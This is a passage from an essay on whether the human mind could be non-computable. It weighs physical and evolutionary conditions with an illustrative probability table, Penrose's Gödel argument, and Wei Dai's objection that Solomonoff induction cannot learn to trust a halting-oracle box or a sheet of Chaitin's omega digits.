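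If they are right about the scales, a simulation that treats neurons as simple switches will leave out something important. A better one could require an enormous amount of computation, but that would not make the brain non-computable. The continuous quantities would make it non-computable only if neurons could use unlimited precision, which noise prevents. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, also hold that consciousness depends on the physical organisation of a system with a metabolism, and they too leave room for artificial consciousness.

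### Multiplying the conditions

Researchers who think a non-computable mind is unlikely can point to the long success of computable laws, and to the fact that nobody has built a hypercomputer, as *On the possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* observed in 2006. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) adds that nobody has proved that an efficient ordinary computer can't simulate the brain, which is easy to explain if the brain is in effect such a computer. This last point is weak evidence, because we might be unable to find a proof even if the brain were non-computable.

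A more systematic argument starts from the conditions that would all have to hold for a mind to be non-computable. A non-computable law would have to act on ordinary matter, and its effects would have to be large enough to change which neurons fire. Cells would need a structure that used those effects, and this use would have to help animals survive or reproduce, or evolution would not have built and maintained the structure. The table gives three imaginary people's probabilities for these conditions. The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of them.

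| Condition, assuming that those above it hold | Sceptic | Undecided | Sympathiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-computable law acts on ordinary matter | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Its effects change which neurons fire | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Cells have structures that exploit it | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Evolution could select this use | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| **All four** | **1 in 1,000,000** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 10** |

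These people's answers differ by a factor of 100,000, mostly because of the two conditions about physics. Kent's probability of 20% for new laws connected with consciousness is much higher than the sceptic would allow, but those laws could still be computable. If one in ten such laws were non-computable (again, only an illustration), the probability would fall to 2% before we considered cells and evolution.

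The conditions are not independent, so each probability should be estimated given that the earlier conditions hold. For example, cells would be unlikely to have an elaborate structure that exploits the law unless evolution had selected it. If the undecided person treats selection as certain once the structure exists, their answer doubles to 1 in 500. People who forget that the conditions are dependent can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability.

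The probability also depends on the exact claim. The claim that no computer can simulate the brain requires only the two conditions about physics, because a non-computable disturbance could affect neurons without benefiting the animal. The undecided person should give this claim a probability of 1 in 100.

Natural selection could favour a non-computable process only if it were faster or used fewer resources than any computable alternative that evolution could have found. Selection acts only on what animals actually do, and some program could match any finite record of behaviour, so selection could never favour a process just for being non-computable.

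Penrose would object to starting from the physics, because he thinks mathematics already gives us evidence that human understanding is non-computable. He infers that the conditions must somehow hold. By Bayes' rule, evidence a hundred times more likely with a non-computable mind than with a computable one would raise the undecided person's probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11, while evidence equally likely either way would not change it. Most logicians do not accept his argument from Gödel's theorem, so for them the probability stays close to where it started.

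### Could a low estimate be built in?

Someone who considered only computable explanations would never conclude that anything was non-computable, whatever the evidence. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised this problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The method covers every program that could have produced the data so far, including programs that give probabilities. A program with *L* binary digits starts with a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, so simpler explanations count for more. If two programs fit the data equally well and one is six digits shorter, the shorter one has 64 times the weight.

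Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined that aliens offer to sell humanity sealed boxes that solve the halting problem. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of, and it never fails. But the AI that screens the offer for fraud uses Solomonoff's weights, which give the aliens' claim a probability of zero because no program answers every halting question correctly. The AI therefore attributes the box's successes to luck. Dai thinks a sensible person would eventually believe the aliens, so the method does not fully capture how we learn from experience.

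The problem remains even if the AI starts with more powerful machines. If it considers every program that can consult a halting oracle, it can believe in the aliens' box, but not in a box that solves the halting problem for those programs. Dai also tried measuring simplicity by length of description in set theory, which covers far more than programs do. A device that could decide the truth of every statement in set theory would then have no finite description, so its probability would again be zero. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later statement of the objection, traces this to Tarski's theorem that a formal language of this kind cannot define its own truth.

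The same post discusses whether Solomonoff induction might still be good enough in practice. *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, an online discussion, describes a case in which it seems not to be. The aliens sell a sheet of paper with the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a program written by tossing a coin will eventually stop. No short program can print these digits. People slowly verify some of them, and all the ones they check are correct. The discussion argues that Solomonoff induction would still give the next digit only a 50% chance of being right.

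That would be true if the AI had to work out the digits without the sheet. But once it has seen the sheet, it can consider a very simple program that predicts each check by copying the next digit from it. Suppose this program is 20 digits longer than one that treats the results as coin tosses. Each successful check halves the coin-toss program's weight relative to the copying program's, so the two have equal weight after 20 checks, and after 30 the copying program has about a thousand times as much. The AI would learn to rely on the sheet, and could learn to rely on the box in the same way. It still could not believe that the box is right about every program, but it would expect the box to pass any test that people could carry out.

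Dai's objection therefore applies more to a belief about infinitely many cases than to practical decisions, and it doesn't apply to anyone who gives a non-computable law even a tiny probability. The sceptic in the table starts at one in a million, and 20 successful predictions, each with a 50% chance of being right by luck, would raise that to about even odds. The experimenters would first have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as a hidden computer.

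A milder version of the worry is harder to dismiss, because physicists prefer laws they can calculate with, and the long record of successful computable laws partly reflects that preference. The record is still impressive, since the laws they tried could have failed. But it is less reassuring about quantum measurements, for which the theory predicts only probabilities. The digits of omega pass every computable test of randomness, so if the results of a series of measurements followed those digits, they would look purely random to physicists.
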